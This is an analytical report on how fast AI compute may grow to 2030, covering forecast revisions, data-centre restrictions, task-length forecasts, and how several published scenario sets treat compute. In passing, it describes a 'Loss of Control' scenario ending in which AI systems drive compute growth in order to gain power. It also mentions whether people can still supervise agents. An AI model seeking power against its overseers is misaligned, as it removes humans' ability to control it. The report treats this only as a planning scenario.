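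In September, SemiAnalysis estimated that only 1.5 of the roughly 20 gigawatts planned in places with local restrictions faced a delay, since most projects already had their permits or would not need them until the restrictions had expired. The restrictions then grew. Texas, which accounts for almost 30% of the capacity planned for 2028, stopped issuing environmental permits to data centres on 21 September. Oregon froze air and water permits until July 2027. Of the 20 main candidates for governor in ten important states, nine wanted a pause on new construction and the other 11 wanted stricter conditions, with the two parties about evenly divided.

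A pause restricts growth more than a condition does, because a developer can meet a condition by paying for a grid upgrade or redesigning a cooling system, but can do nothing about a permit that the state has stopped issuing. Barkin and colleagues calculated that roughly 30 gigawatts of the 2028 capacity would be exposed if pro-pause candidates won wherever they were running, and 5.7 gigawatts if the less restrictive candidates won. The length of the Texas freeze matters most. The state could reopen permits soon after its grid operator completes an audit, due on 10 December, or wait until new laws take effect in late summer 2027, when the freeze would have lasted almost a year.

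Lee (2026), in *US voters' backlash against data centers tests AI growth and Musk's empire*, reported Democratic victories in Texas, Georgia and Ohio and attributed them to frustration with data centres' use of electricity and water and the costs they pass on to their neighbours. But the newsletter Transformer judged in November that AI had not decided many votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The effect on compute depends more on what politicians believe about the result than on which reading is right. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* had warned that defeats for prominent supporters of data centres could encourage other politicians to copy the bans already in force in New York and many towns.

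Investors were uneasy too. On 12 November, *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) reported that shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, had lost 23.4% since January. They had been down about 41% before jumping 30.8% in the previous week. Oracle's shares had lost 34.4% over the year. Low share prices matter to companies like these because they are still raising money to build. CoreWeave was planning to borrow at least another $4 billion. Thoelcke also quotes Stephanie Link of the investment firm Hightower, who had expected the world to spend $7 trillion on data centres by 2030 and now thought it might be $3 trillion or $4 trillion.

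### SemiAnalysis cuts its forecast

On 13 November, SemiAnalysis revised its forecast of worldwide spending on AI chips, only 11 days after the previous version. The forecast comes from SemiAnalysis' *Accelerator & HBM Model*, which the firm sells to institutions, so the public figures come from outlets that have summarised it. The fullest account is by 456X Semi-AI (2026), in *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook*. Combined with the totals in EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026), it gives this picture (the earlier figures for 2027 to 2029 follow from the percentages):

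| Year | Earlier forecast | Forecast of 13 November | Change | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | About $392 billion | $392 billion | Almost none | Not given |
| 2027 | About $774 billion | $627 billion | −19% | 60% |
| 2028 | About $1,050 billion | $758 billion | −28% | 21% |
| 2029 | About $1,350 billion | $796 billion | −41% | 5% |
| 2030 | $1,531 billion | $923 billion | −40% | 16% |

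SemiAnalysis gave most weight to two causes. The leading developers had added new revenue more slowly in the third quarter of 2026, which makes it harder for them to cover the cost of more compute. Lenders and shareholders had also become more cautious, particularly about projects not backed by one of the big cloud companies. SemiAnalysis ranked the election third and expected it to delay 5.8 gigawatts of American capacity that had been due to open between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

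The caution about unsupported projects fits Epoch AI's study of Anthropic, which found that lenders were more willing to lend when a company such as Google or Broadcom shared the risk. SemiAnalysis cut its forecasts most where no such company does. It lowered its estimate of Nvidia's revenue from AI computing by 22% for 2027 and 66% for 2030, because Nvidia sells more to small cloud companies with weak finances. It left its estimate of Broadcom's shipments unchanged.

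Much of the reduction comes from lower prices, not fewer chips. For 2030, SemiAnalysis cut spending by 40% but cut the area of silicon in the chips, a fair measure of how much the factories will make, by only 15%. Spending per unit of area therefore fell by:

1 − (0.60 ÷ 0.85) ≈ 29%

On a logarithmic scale, lower prices account for about two-thirds of the 2030 cut and lower volume for one-third. Over 2026 to 2030 as a whole, forecast spending fell by 31%, and TMTPost's *SemiAnalysis大幅下修AI算力预测* also reports that forecast silicon area fell by 17%, so the split is about even. The exception is 2028, when SemiAnalysis expects 30% less high-bandwidth memory than before, slightly more than the 28% cut in spending. The forecast for that year does seem to be for fewer chips.

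"Price" here means average spending per unit of silicon area. SemiAnalysis expects cheaper memory and lower profit margins at Nvidia, but a shift from Nvidia's expensive chips to cheaper ones would also lower the average. In 2028 and 2029, SemiAnalysis expects silicon area to grow by 80% and 57% while spending grows by 21% and 5%, so the price has to fall by about a third in each year. If it doesn't, the same spending will buy far fewer chips than forecast.

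### Full data centres and a record share sale

At the time, prices for existing compute were rising. Thoelcke reports that CoreWeave was largely sold out through 2027 and that prices for its older chips had risen 30% to 50% in a quarter. Oracle had 97.9% of its chips in use and was renewing expired contracts at a 20% premium. Both companies want investors to believe demand is strong, but CoreWeave's revenue had grown 168% in a year.

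Thoelcke argues that data centres can be full even if the smaller spending forecasts are correct, and the dates support this. Customers renting every available chip in 2026 and 2027 is good evidence that those chips will stay in use, but weaker evidence about 2029, because scarcity may end once the capacity under construction opens. Lenders may also be cautious while rents are high, since they have to consider what a chip will earn for several years after the shortage.

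Anthropic's flotation on 19 November is better evidence against a general loss of confidence among investors. Six days after SemiAnalysis had cited tighter financing, Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever. It had spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter. At that pace, $81 billion would cover about two years of compute, but it would last just under one year if spending kept quadrupling annually. Customers' payments will make the money last longer, but the sale still pays for only a short period of growth at the recent rate. Anthropic is also one of the companies that investors trust most, whereas SemiAnalysis was worried about loans to smaller builders.

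### How far ahead growth is fixed

The cuts are larger for later years because less has been decided about those years. In June 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that its forecast for North American capacity at the end of that year had barely changed in six months. It had changed by about 1% for capacity that the big cloud companies were building for themselves, and by less than 5% for capacity that landlords were building for tenants. In November, new information about revenue, lending and politics again barely changed the forecast for 2026, but it cut the spending forecast for 2029 by two-fifths. In the revised forecast, spending nearly stops growing in 2029, which is also when companies' existing orders would run out at the 2026 rate of spending.

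A finished building allows its owner to install chips but doesn't fix how many the owner will buy, at what price, or in which month. The forecast for 2027 is the strongest evidence of this. Twelve days after calling that year's construction largely locked in, SemiAnalysis cut its forecast for chip spending by 19%. Price explains some of the cut, but SemiAnalysis also lowered the power it expects Nvidia's chips to draw in 2027 by 14%.

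A revision shows how far one forecaster changed its mind, not the range of possible outcomes. SemiAnalysis could raise the figures again if revenue recovers, and it is still more optimistic about developers' revenue than the market consensus. The day before the revision, the research firm Bernstein put the consensus for capital expenditure in 2028 at about $1.6 trillion, using chip forecasts from before the election.

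Even the lower forecast has spending in 2030 at 2.4 times its 2026 level. To see what that means for the compute stock, a planner can start from 52 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, with 32 million of them sold that year, and assume that chips keep improving by 30% to 49% a year for the same money:

| Year | Growth in chip spending | Growth of the compute stock |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 60% | 2.3 to 2.5 times |
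| 2028 | 21% | 1.9 to 2.1 times |
| 2029 | 5% | 1.6 to 1.8 times |
| 2030 | 16% | 1.6 to 1.8 times |

On these assumptions the stock would be 11 to 16 times larger at the end of 2030 than at the end of 2026. That is enough for the claimed tenfold increase but well short of the 46-fold increase that the recent rate implies. If prices fall as quickly as SemiAnalysis expects, the stock will grow faster. The extra silicon alone would support the upper figures for 2028 and 2029, and if each square millimetre also did 20% more calculations every year, the stock would grow by a factor of about 2.1 in 2029. That is still below the recent rate of 2.6, but the difference between 1.6 and 2.1 for that year comes entirely from assumptions about prices and chip design, since both figures use the same spending forecast.

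## How much compute growth matters to what AI can do

The growth rate of AI compute to 2030 is uncertain, but planners should treat it as a critical uncertainty and build scenarios around it only if a different rate would change the answer to their question. If they are asking what AI will be able to do in 2030, they need to know how much less capable it would be if compute growth slowed.

### What a slowdown would do to task lengths

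Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) made such an estimate in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure capability by "time horizon", a metric from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. An AI agent's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. An agent with a one-hour horizon at 50% reliability succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person an hour.

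From 2019 to 2025, the 50% horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3 times a year. OpenAI's research compute, which covers training and experiments but not serving customers, grew at nearly the same rate. Whitfill and colleagues connect the two trends with a model in two parts. First, task length depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Second, algorithms improve because developers run experiments, which also take compute:

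growth of algorithmic efficiency = (λ ÷ β) × growth of experimental compute

Here λ measures how much extra experiments speed up research, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The ratio is about 0.95 in an estimate for OpenAI, so algorithms improve almost as fast as experimental compute grows. If training and experiments keep their shares of the research budget, the two parts combine into a simple rule:

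growth of task length = constant × growth of research compute

Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of task length. Both rates are measured on a logarithmic scale, so half of fourfold annual growth is twofold annual growth.

The rule requires that a given percentage increase in compute always produce the same percentage increase in the length of tasks models can complete, whatever the scale. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family use the same algorithms but differ in size. A single slope fitted both families well. It implies that, with the same algorithms, models trained with ten times the compute can complete tasks about 2.8 times as long. The gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models, and Whitfill and colleagues do not consider two families decisive.

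Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. On that projection, OpenAI's compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. The researchers assumed that the 2029–2030 rate would continue. In their forecast, agents can complete month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 as a simple extrapolation of the trend suggests. The delay is longer at 80% reliability, seven years, because agents reach that level later and more of the remaining progress has to happen while compute is growing slowly. When the researchers allowed for diminishing returns to compute, the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability grew from two years to seven.

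They call the scenario primarily illustrative, and it excludes the important possibility of a software-only acceleration, in which AI systems would improve algorithms so quickly that progress would keep accelerating without more hardware. The model cannot produce this because its research progress depends only on experimental compute. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, since halving compute growth still cuts the growth of task length by about 45%, compared with 50% without them. But that calculation is based on OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, and a company could add AI researchers much faster.

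### Task lengths since the forecast

Task lengths have grown faster than the forecast assumed. According to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), the 50% horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year. METR's latest measurements are in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

Compute growth alone does not explain the change. Under the proportional rule, OpenAI's research compute would also have had to grow about tenfold a year. Its total computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, and tripling its budget in 2026 would buy about 4.5 times as much computing power if chips improved by 49%. OpenAI could have moved chips from serving customers to research, but it would have had to move a great many.

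Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* connects the acceleration with the arrival of reasoning models. Developers were using more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and were giving models more inference compute to work through each problem. Progress sped up around that time on three of the four capability measures Epoch AI examined, but not on the fourth, which is based on a test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Some of the faster progress may therefore come from inference compute, which Whitfill and colleagues leave out of their figures.

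Going from day-long to month-long tasks takes 4.3 doublings, since a working month is about 20 working days. That would take 30 months at the old pace and 16 at the new, faster one. If agents could succeed at day-long tasks half the time at the end of 2026, the faster pace would bring them to the same success rate on month-long tasks in spring 2028, before a slowdown starting that year had much effect.

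The new pace may not apply at 80% reliability. In early 2026, participants in the forum discussion *METR time horizons now 10x year* noticed that the 50% and 80% horizons were no longer rising at the same rate, so the seven-year delay may have shrunk less than the four-year one.

### Whether better algorithms need more compute

The data that Whitfill and colleagues used imply that better algorithms cut the training compute needed to handle tasks of a given length about 3.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 37). Training compute grew about fourfold a year, so on the central estimate algorithms and compute each supplied roughly half of the progress. Halving compute growth would halve progress if algorithms improve only as fast as compute for experiments grows, but cut it by only about a quarter if algorithms would improve at the same pace anyway.

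Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds that the compute needed for a given capability falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more. It notes that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

The argument that algorithms depend on compute is that researchers have to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

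software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

With this formula, doubling research labour increases the speed of progress by 46%, and doubling both inputs doubles the speed. METR had estimated that AI caused 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli replies that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more compute. Counting that extra compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. The reply is plausible, and Anthropic's total compute spending has grown about fourfold a year, but that total includes compute for customers.

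Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of research without running into a shortage of compute, which counts against the view that extra labour is nearly useless without extra chips. Davidson still considers it plausible that compute will become a bottleneck later. Small experiments can also produce methods that work at scale. Muon, a technique for adjusting a model's parameters during training, emerged from a public contest to train a small language model quickly on eight H100s. Developers have since used it to train large models such as GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2.

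Algorithms might also depend on compute because some work well only in large training runs, and developers benefit from these only if the runs keep growing. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives the example of a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the model for each token. To illustrate with invented numbers, it might save 10% of the compute in a small run and 75% in a run 100,000 times larger.

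Davidson thinks this matters less than it first appears, because companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and training runs don't grow much in that time. Even over a full year, the effect could be modest. If a 2026 model takes 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ to match it, the measured gain is about threefold. If the company trained the new design with the 10²⁵ FLOP it had used in 2025, the gain might be only 2.5-fold. These numbers are also invented, and Davidson wants AI companies to publish the real ones.

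In experiments that bear on both arguments, Patel and Han (2026, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*) trained small models with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, combining publicly known model designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data improved efficiency 12-fold over the period, and better designs improved it 3.7-fold. Together, these gains amount to about 1.9-fold a year, well below the usual estimates for large models.

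Patel and Han suggest that new designs helped mainly by making larger amounts of compute usable. In that case, new designs would improve capability much less if training runs stopped growing. Better data helped even at a fixed size, but large models may be less sensitive to its quality. Patel and Han's largest experiment took about one fifty-millionth of the compute used to train Grok 4, so it is very uncertain whether the results apply to leading models. Experiments can also miss important techniques. The forum comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* objects that another study of algorithmic progress tested only six techniques. It lists more than a dozen from recent Chinese models that the study left out.

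A slowdown in compute growth would probably reduce algorithmic progress, though by less than Whitfill and colleagues assume in their forecast. In Greenblatt's formula, a company with a third of the research compute it would otherwise have had could keep up the same pace with about 2.5 times the labour. AI could supply that labour, but it would need compute too, and the company would have to take some of that from experiments or customers. Whitfill has since co-written a July 2026 METR note on whether AI could speed up AI research enough for the acceleration to sustain itself.

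### OpenAI's pretraining record

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). These data seemed likely to show whether compute or algorithms were driving progress. Pretraining is the main phase of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a text. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. OpenAI tested every model on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training.

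GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to KIberblick, while one of the newest models is at about 0.76. The typical probability of the correct token therefore rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. The faster rate is based on less than a year of data.

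A bigger training run, better algorithms or better data can each reduce loss. Under a standard scaling law, steady growth in compute makes loss fall more and more slowly, so it would not explain a sharp acceleration by itself. OpenAI's chart can't be used to find the explanation because it plots loss against dates. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. Cotra and colleagues worked from the same 13 models and discuss what additional data would help.

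*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes a member of METR's staff, speaking personally, who sees efficiency as a large part of the acceleration in AI research and therefore considers loss a better measure than compute. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user offers a less dramatic explanation, in which OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. That would have let it apply two years of accumulated research and use chips it already had for several larger runs in quick succession. If so, compute and algorithms both contributed, and the steep part of the curve is partly a delayed result of earlier spending. This explanation fits the dates, but outsiders cannot verify it without knowing the size of each run.

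The shape of the curve may be partly an artefact of the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase reports this concern but doubts it, though OpenAI acknowledges that the test sample is small.

The flat part of the loss curve is more useful to a planner than the steep part, because it shows that models can become far more capable while loss barely changes. This happened between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models with roughly the same pretraining loss, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. Their capability scores were 127 and 149 respectively, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), who published Anthropic's loss curve in December, also points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning.

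In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates how much of the progress in open-weight models is not reflected in their pretraining loss. Among reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, capability rose about 52% as fast as it did among the best open models (95% interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for closed models. If it does, slower growth in pretraining compute would not affect roughly half of the progress, provided developers still had enough compute for reinforcement learning and inference.

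### When compute growth changes the answer

A planner can roughly estimate this by comparing two paths for the compute stock from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030, one at the recent growth rate and one based on SemiAnalysis' revised spending forecast. The comparison below assumes that the leading developers' research compute grows in line with the world's stock. For electricity, it assumes that the efficiency of the whole stock improves about 1.4-fold a year, as it has in the record-holding data centres.

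| | Stock grows 46-fold | Stock grows 11- to 16-fold |
|---|---|---|
| **Electricity for AI chips** | About 11 times the 2026 level | 2.6 to 3.8 times the 2026 level |
| **Task length, if algorithms depend on compute** | On trend | 13 to 18 months behind |
| **Task length, if algorithms improve regardless** | On trend | 7 to 9 months behind |

For a grid operator, compute growth is clearly a critical uncertainty, because the faster path needs about three to four times as much electricity as the slower one. The dispute about algorithms hardly changes that. Better algorithms would reduce electricity demand only if companies responded by running fewer chips, and they may well find more uses for the chips instead.

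For a planner concerned with capability, how much a slowdown matters depends on the milestone. Agents could manage month-long software tasks half the time by 2030 whether or not compute growth slows, because at the current pace they would get there well before then. For this milestone, compute growth would be uncertain but secondary, and the planner could use the scenario axis for something else, such as whether people can still supervise those agents.

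A delay of a year or more matters if it moves a milestone past the planning horizon. That is more likely for very long tasks and work that requires high reliability. It is also more likely if the length of tasks AI can handle goes back to doubling every seven months. A delay could also matter to a government that needs the time to pass a law or test a safeguard. At the current pace, agents 13 to 18 months behind can handle only tasks 1/12 to 1/32 as long.

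The dispute about algorithms matters most if compute stops growing, for example because a war cuts off the supply of chips. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, task lengths would then gradually stop growing too. If algorithms kept improving anyway, progress would continue at about half its previous pace. If AI systems were already doing most of the research and could improve algorithms without more chips, progress might hardly slow. A planner who includes such a halt in compute growth also has to decide how far AI research can continue on existing chips.

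## How published scenario sets treat compute

Several published AI scenario sets have horizons between 2030 and 2032, and none of them gives compute its own axis. In most of them, compute grows faster in some scenarios than in others, but the causes differ. In some scenarios a chip shortage slows AI down, and in others disappointing AI makes investors stop paying for chips.

### The British government's two sets

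The UK Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) had five critical uncertainties and covered compute only indirectly, under "Ownership, access, and constraints". That uncertainty combined who controls AI systems, how easily people can use them, and what limits their availability. Each scenario received a single score for all three, from 1 to 5. "AI Disrupts the Workforce" and "AI Disappoints" both scored 1, although AI was very capable in the first and weak in the second. Readers could not tell from the score whether AI was hard to get because a few companies controlled it or because there were too few chips.

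In the June 2026 set, GO-Science moved constraints into the capability uncertainty because it considered the two more directly related. Compute is now one of eight sub-factors of capability, along with data, algorithmic efficiency and the automation of AI research. The evidence listed under compute is mixed. The computing power of leading clusters has doubled every ten months since 2020, and GO-Science expects them to be up to 20 times as powerful by 2028 as they are today. But it also cites Edelman and Ho's argument that longer lead times could slow growth and deter investors. The 20-fold figure looks too high for the trend it is based on. Doubling every ten months gives an eightfold increase between June 2026 and the end of 2028, and a 20-fold increase would take until early 2030.

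Progress slows after 2028 in two of the five scenarios. In Slow Burn, developers run into compute constraints, the limits of current model designs, and a shortage of good data for specialised work. In Open Frontier, a geopolitical conflict disrupts supply chains and reduces the available compute. Both scenarios score 1 out of 5 for capability, which still means considerably better AI than in 2026. AI share prices also fall in 2028 in both scenarios.

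The different causes of the slowdown lead to different worlds. In Slow Burn, businesses adopt AI cautiously because of public opposition, legal liability and unreliable systems, not because they lack compute. Defences against cyberattacks generally keep up. In Open Frontier, businesses cannot get enough compute for the best models, so they turn to open-weight models, which need less compute and which anyone can download and modify. China becomes the main supplier outside the United States and Europe, and criminals can remove the models' safeguards. Wack's complaint about mere high and low numbers does not apply to either scenario, because each gives the slowdown a cause and follows its consequences.

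Compute is also short in the three faster scenarios, but there the cause is demand. In Augmented Growth, AI use has outgrown the electricity grid and data centres, so organisations have to choose where to deploy it. In Transformation Economy, high energy prices and planning rules hold back construction in Britain, and British companies rent computing from the rest of Europe. In Take-Off, shortages limit adoption only slightly. All five scenarios therefore include "compute constraints", but the term refers to limits on developing better models in the slow scenarios and to too little inference compute to meet demand in the fast ones.

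The fast scenarios can combine shortages with rapid growth in compute. For the scenarios with high adoption and many lost jobs, GO-Science assumes that investment in computing infrastructure accelerates and that the world's stock of AI chips keeps growing exponentially. It calls these assumptions highly uncertain and recommends more modelling, but it does not give a growth rate. Growth of 1.5 or 2.6 times a year would be exponential, so a department estimating Transformation Economy's electricity needs would have to choose the rate itself.

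The slowdown may also begin too late to produce the capabilities described. GO-Science reports that leading models could complete 12-hour software tasks half the time in February 2026, and that this length was doubling about every seven months. Taking a working month as 160 hours:

months until month-long tasks = 7 × log₂(160 ÷ 12) ≈ 26

That gives April 2028, even at the older, slower pace. AI completes month-long tasks in the two middle scenarios, but only software tasks that take people days in the two slow ones. The slow scenarios therefore hold only if progress on software tasks slows before 2028. GO-Science warns that the measure covers one kind of work at partial reliability and says it did not extrapolate from the measure to build the scenarios, so the slow ones remain reasonable for less tidy work.

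Capability has a single score, so the set also has no scenario in which compute growth slows but better algorithms still advance AI quickly. A planner who believes algorithms can improve without many more chips would have to add one. GO-Science considers estimates of likelihood outside the scope of its work.

### The health department's adaptation

The Department of Health and Social Care has used the 2026 set to test its strategies, and GO-Science presents the exercise as a model for other departments. The health department kept the framework but assumed high AI capability as a baseline, because it saw the question for health and care as how the UK deploys, governs and gains from advanced AI, not whether such AI will exist. It kept Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and made each more extreme by extending it further into the future. It then interviewed clinicians, regulators,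 academics and people in the AI industry to check whether the results were credible.

This removed both scenarios in which compute problems slow the progress of AI. It also removed the 2028 fall in share prices, the conflict that cuts off chips, and the only scenario in which open-weight models compete with the best. Planners can still test a hospital system that depends on one American supplier, because Transformation Economy has just two dominant American companies, but they can't test what happens to that system if the supplier's investors lose confidence.

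Slow Burn would also have been useful for its account of health care, in which public opposition deters some uses of AI in medicine and AI replaces few health workers. All three retained scenarios involve large potential benefits from AI, in health or across every field. The department could use them to test a staffing plan that relies on AI to free up doctors' time against obstacles such as unemployment, rationed compute or unsafe systems, but not against AI that is simply less useful than the department had hoped.

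The choice was defensible. Even the slow scenarios have much better AI than hospitals use today, so for many decisions the speed of adoption probably matters more than another year of frontier progress. The retained scenarios still include limits on running AI, and their capability scores range from 3 to 5, so the department openly set a minimum capability level rather than a single one.

The department's explanation does not make clear whether it assumes high capability in order to study deployment or claims that advanced AI will exist in any case. If this is an assumption, the department could add a separate test in which AI disappoints, using GO-Science's exercise for trends that fail to continue, but it would see no need for one if it is claiming that advanced AI will exist.

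### Four speeds of progress from the OECD

Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) wrote *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. The paper instead starts with how fast AI improves and then lists possible causes. The task lengths below are for software tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate by mid-2030.

| Scenario | What happens to compute | Task length |
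|---|---|---|
| **Progress Stalls** | Developers may be unable to keep scaling it, or investment may drop sharply | 4 hours |
| **Progress Slows** | Lower returns put investors off, and bottlenecks in energy and infrastructure get in the way | 2 days |
| **Progress Continues** | It grows on trend, with no serious limit before 2030 | 24 days |
| **Progress Accelerates** | It keeps growing, while new breakthroughs and AI coding assistants speed up research | Over a month |

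Compute grows quickly in the two faster scenarios. In the two slower ones it may or may not, because Hobbs and colleagues allow for progress that stalls for technical reasons while investment stays high. This makes the set flexible, but a grid operator would have to decide which version of Progress Stalls to plan for before using it, because one version needs far more electricity than the other.

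Compute also plays no part in calculating the task lengths. Hobbs and colleagues started with METR's measurements and varied only the doubling time. It stays constant in Progress Continues, lengthens by 30% with each doubling in Progress Slows, and shortens by 10% in Progress Accelerates. For Progress Stalls, they assumed AI would level off at twice the task length it could manage when they wrote.

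That last assumption is already out of date. The paper uses information up to October 2025 and puts the ceiling for software at four hours, but models had reached 12 hours by February 2026, when the OECD published the paper. Planners can no longer use Progress Stalls as written, at least for software. The spending evidence is also out of date. As a reason to doubt a slowdown, the paper cites a forecast that the five highest-spending American companies would invest $736 billion across 2025 and 2026. By July 2026, the largest technology companies expected to spend slightly more than that in 2026 alone.

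Hobbs and colleagues rely on Epoch AI's feasibility study to conclude that compute can keep growing at its current pace through 2030. In the same passage, they describe limits on power and water as "critical uncertainties". The two statements are compatible because growth that is possible may still not happen. The electricity used to train leading models has grown 2.3-fold a year since 2011, and governments will have to decide how much of the supply AI may take from other uses. Water is more of a local problem. Concerns about it temporarily halted a data centre project in Chile, though some new designs need no fresh supply.

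Power and water do not function as critical uncertainties in this set, though. They appear among several possible reasons for Progress Slows, but they do not define any scenario. Hobbs and colleagues seem to use the term for an important open question about AI's inputs, so the label alone does not show that the set explores a power shortage.

They assign no probabilities because they consider the future of AI too uncertain. The experts they consulted expected AI in 2030 to fall somewhere between Progress Slows and Progress Continues, but accepted that a wide range of outcomes was plausible. Those interviews took place before the task lengths of 2026 were known.

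### Compute that follows the story

*The future of AI*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, contains five main scenarios, each with two endings. The scenarios differ on whether AI rapidly automates AI research and on whether one developer or several dominate. The think tank deliberately left compute out as a variable.

The Centre for Future Generations began with a long list of factors and kept nine that were as independent of each other as possible. It classed chip supply, a Chinese move against Taiwan and a global economic crisis as "upstream" and dropped all three. It argued that a chip shortage matters mainly because it makes automated AI research less likely, and automated research was already one of the nine. Treating each of the nine factors as a yes-or-no question gave 2⁹ = 512 combinations, and the researchers discarded those that were implausible or irrelevant.

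The filter suits a reader who cares about AI capability, because it avoids counting the same cause twice. It suits a grid operator less well, because a chip shortage affects electricity demand directly, whether or not AI can do AI research.

Even so, this set is the most explicit about how compute varies. After writing the stories, the Centre for Future Generations estimated the largest training run in each year and gave each scenario its own starting rate of growth:

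- **Plateau:** 2.5 times a year
- **Big AI:** 3 times a year
- **Diplomacy and Arms Race:** 3.25 times a year
- **Take-off:** 3.5 times a year

If the growth rates held constant for five years, the largest run would grow by a factor of about 98 at the lowest rate and about 525 at the highest. The researchers also assumed that growth would slow over time, most in Plateau and least in Take-off, so the gap between the scenarios is wider than that. They expected constraints from power, chip manufacturing, data and latency to slow growth in every scenario, and weak investment to slow it further in Plateau.

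All of these rates are below the historical one. In its background material, the Centre for Future Generations gives growth of 4 to 5 times a year since 2010 and warns that no such trend is guaranteed to continue. None of the main scenarios starts with that trend continuing. That choice looks defensible now, because growth of about 3.5 times a year is roughly what remains once training runs stop getting longer. But a planner who wants to test a policy against the full historical rate will need to add a scenario.

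Each scenario's compute growth rate follows from its story. Plateau reverses the order of events in Slow Burn, because developers have plenty of compute at first but run out of good data, and larger models stop improving much. Investors then lose interest, so compute growth slows. Both scenarios have slower compute growth and disappointing AI, but the early warnings would show up in chip deliveries for Slow Burn and in how much each new model improves on the last for Plateau.

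Single events also change the pace of compute growth in some of the endings. An invasion of Taiwan slows it in Hot War, and a major AI accident slows it in both versions of Diplomacy. In Silicon Blackmail, the leading companies lose interest in bigger training runs because they are earning so much from products. In Decentralised Mayhem, developers increase training in 2029 to build defences against AI-driven cyberattacks. In Loss of Control, compute growth speeds up in 2031 and 2032 because AI systems are trying to gain power.

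Plateau also has the most instructive branch in any of these sets, because its two endings involve the same amount of compute but differ in how much capability it produces. At the start of 2027, an invented company called FrontierAI begins a training run with five times as much compute as any public model has used. In one ending, the new model is only slightly better, AI shares collapse, and a mild "AI winter" follows. In the other, the model works well, rivals copy it, and hackers soon have something similar. The compute is available despite a recession because companies had already paid for the data centres and started building them. In effect, Plateau treats compute for the next year or two as predetermined and its usefulness as the critical uncertainty.

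The Centre for Future Generations considered assigning likelihoods and decided not to, because it wanted policymakers to examine each path and the decisions that could lead to it.

### One compute forecast for every future

*AI 2027* (2025), a detailed story by the AI Futures Project about AI overtaking human researchers, came with a separate compute forecast that did not depend on the story's other predictions. That forecast had the world's AI compute reaching 435 gigawatts (GW) by 2030, according to the *Compute Forecast* from Europe 2031, a later scenario about Europe's place in the AI economy. Europe 2031 builds on this work but projects slower growth, from about 30 GW at the beginning of 2026 to about 370 GW by 2031. Its yearly growth factor falls from around 2.2 now to 1.25 at the end.

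The main reason for the slowdown is a shortage of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Using an estimate by the chip researcher Dylan Patel, Europe 2031 assumes there will be around 700 of these machines by 2031. If they made only AI chips from 2026 on, they could in theory supply 780 to 870 GW. But other products need some of that capacity, and memory and packaging are also bottlenecks. If half the capacity went to AI chips, the total would be 390 to 430 GW.

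A planner has to confirm the units before using these growth factors, because gigawatts measure electrical power and most other compute statistics measure computing. The factors from 2.2 to 1.25 do fit gigawatts. If growth falls by the same proportion each year, the five yearly factors are about 2.2, 1.91, 1.66, 1.44 and 1.25, and:

30 GW × 2.2 × 1.91 × 1.66 × 1.44 × 1.25 ≈ 376 GW

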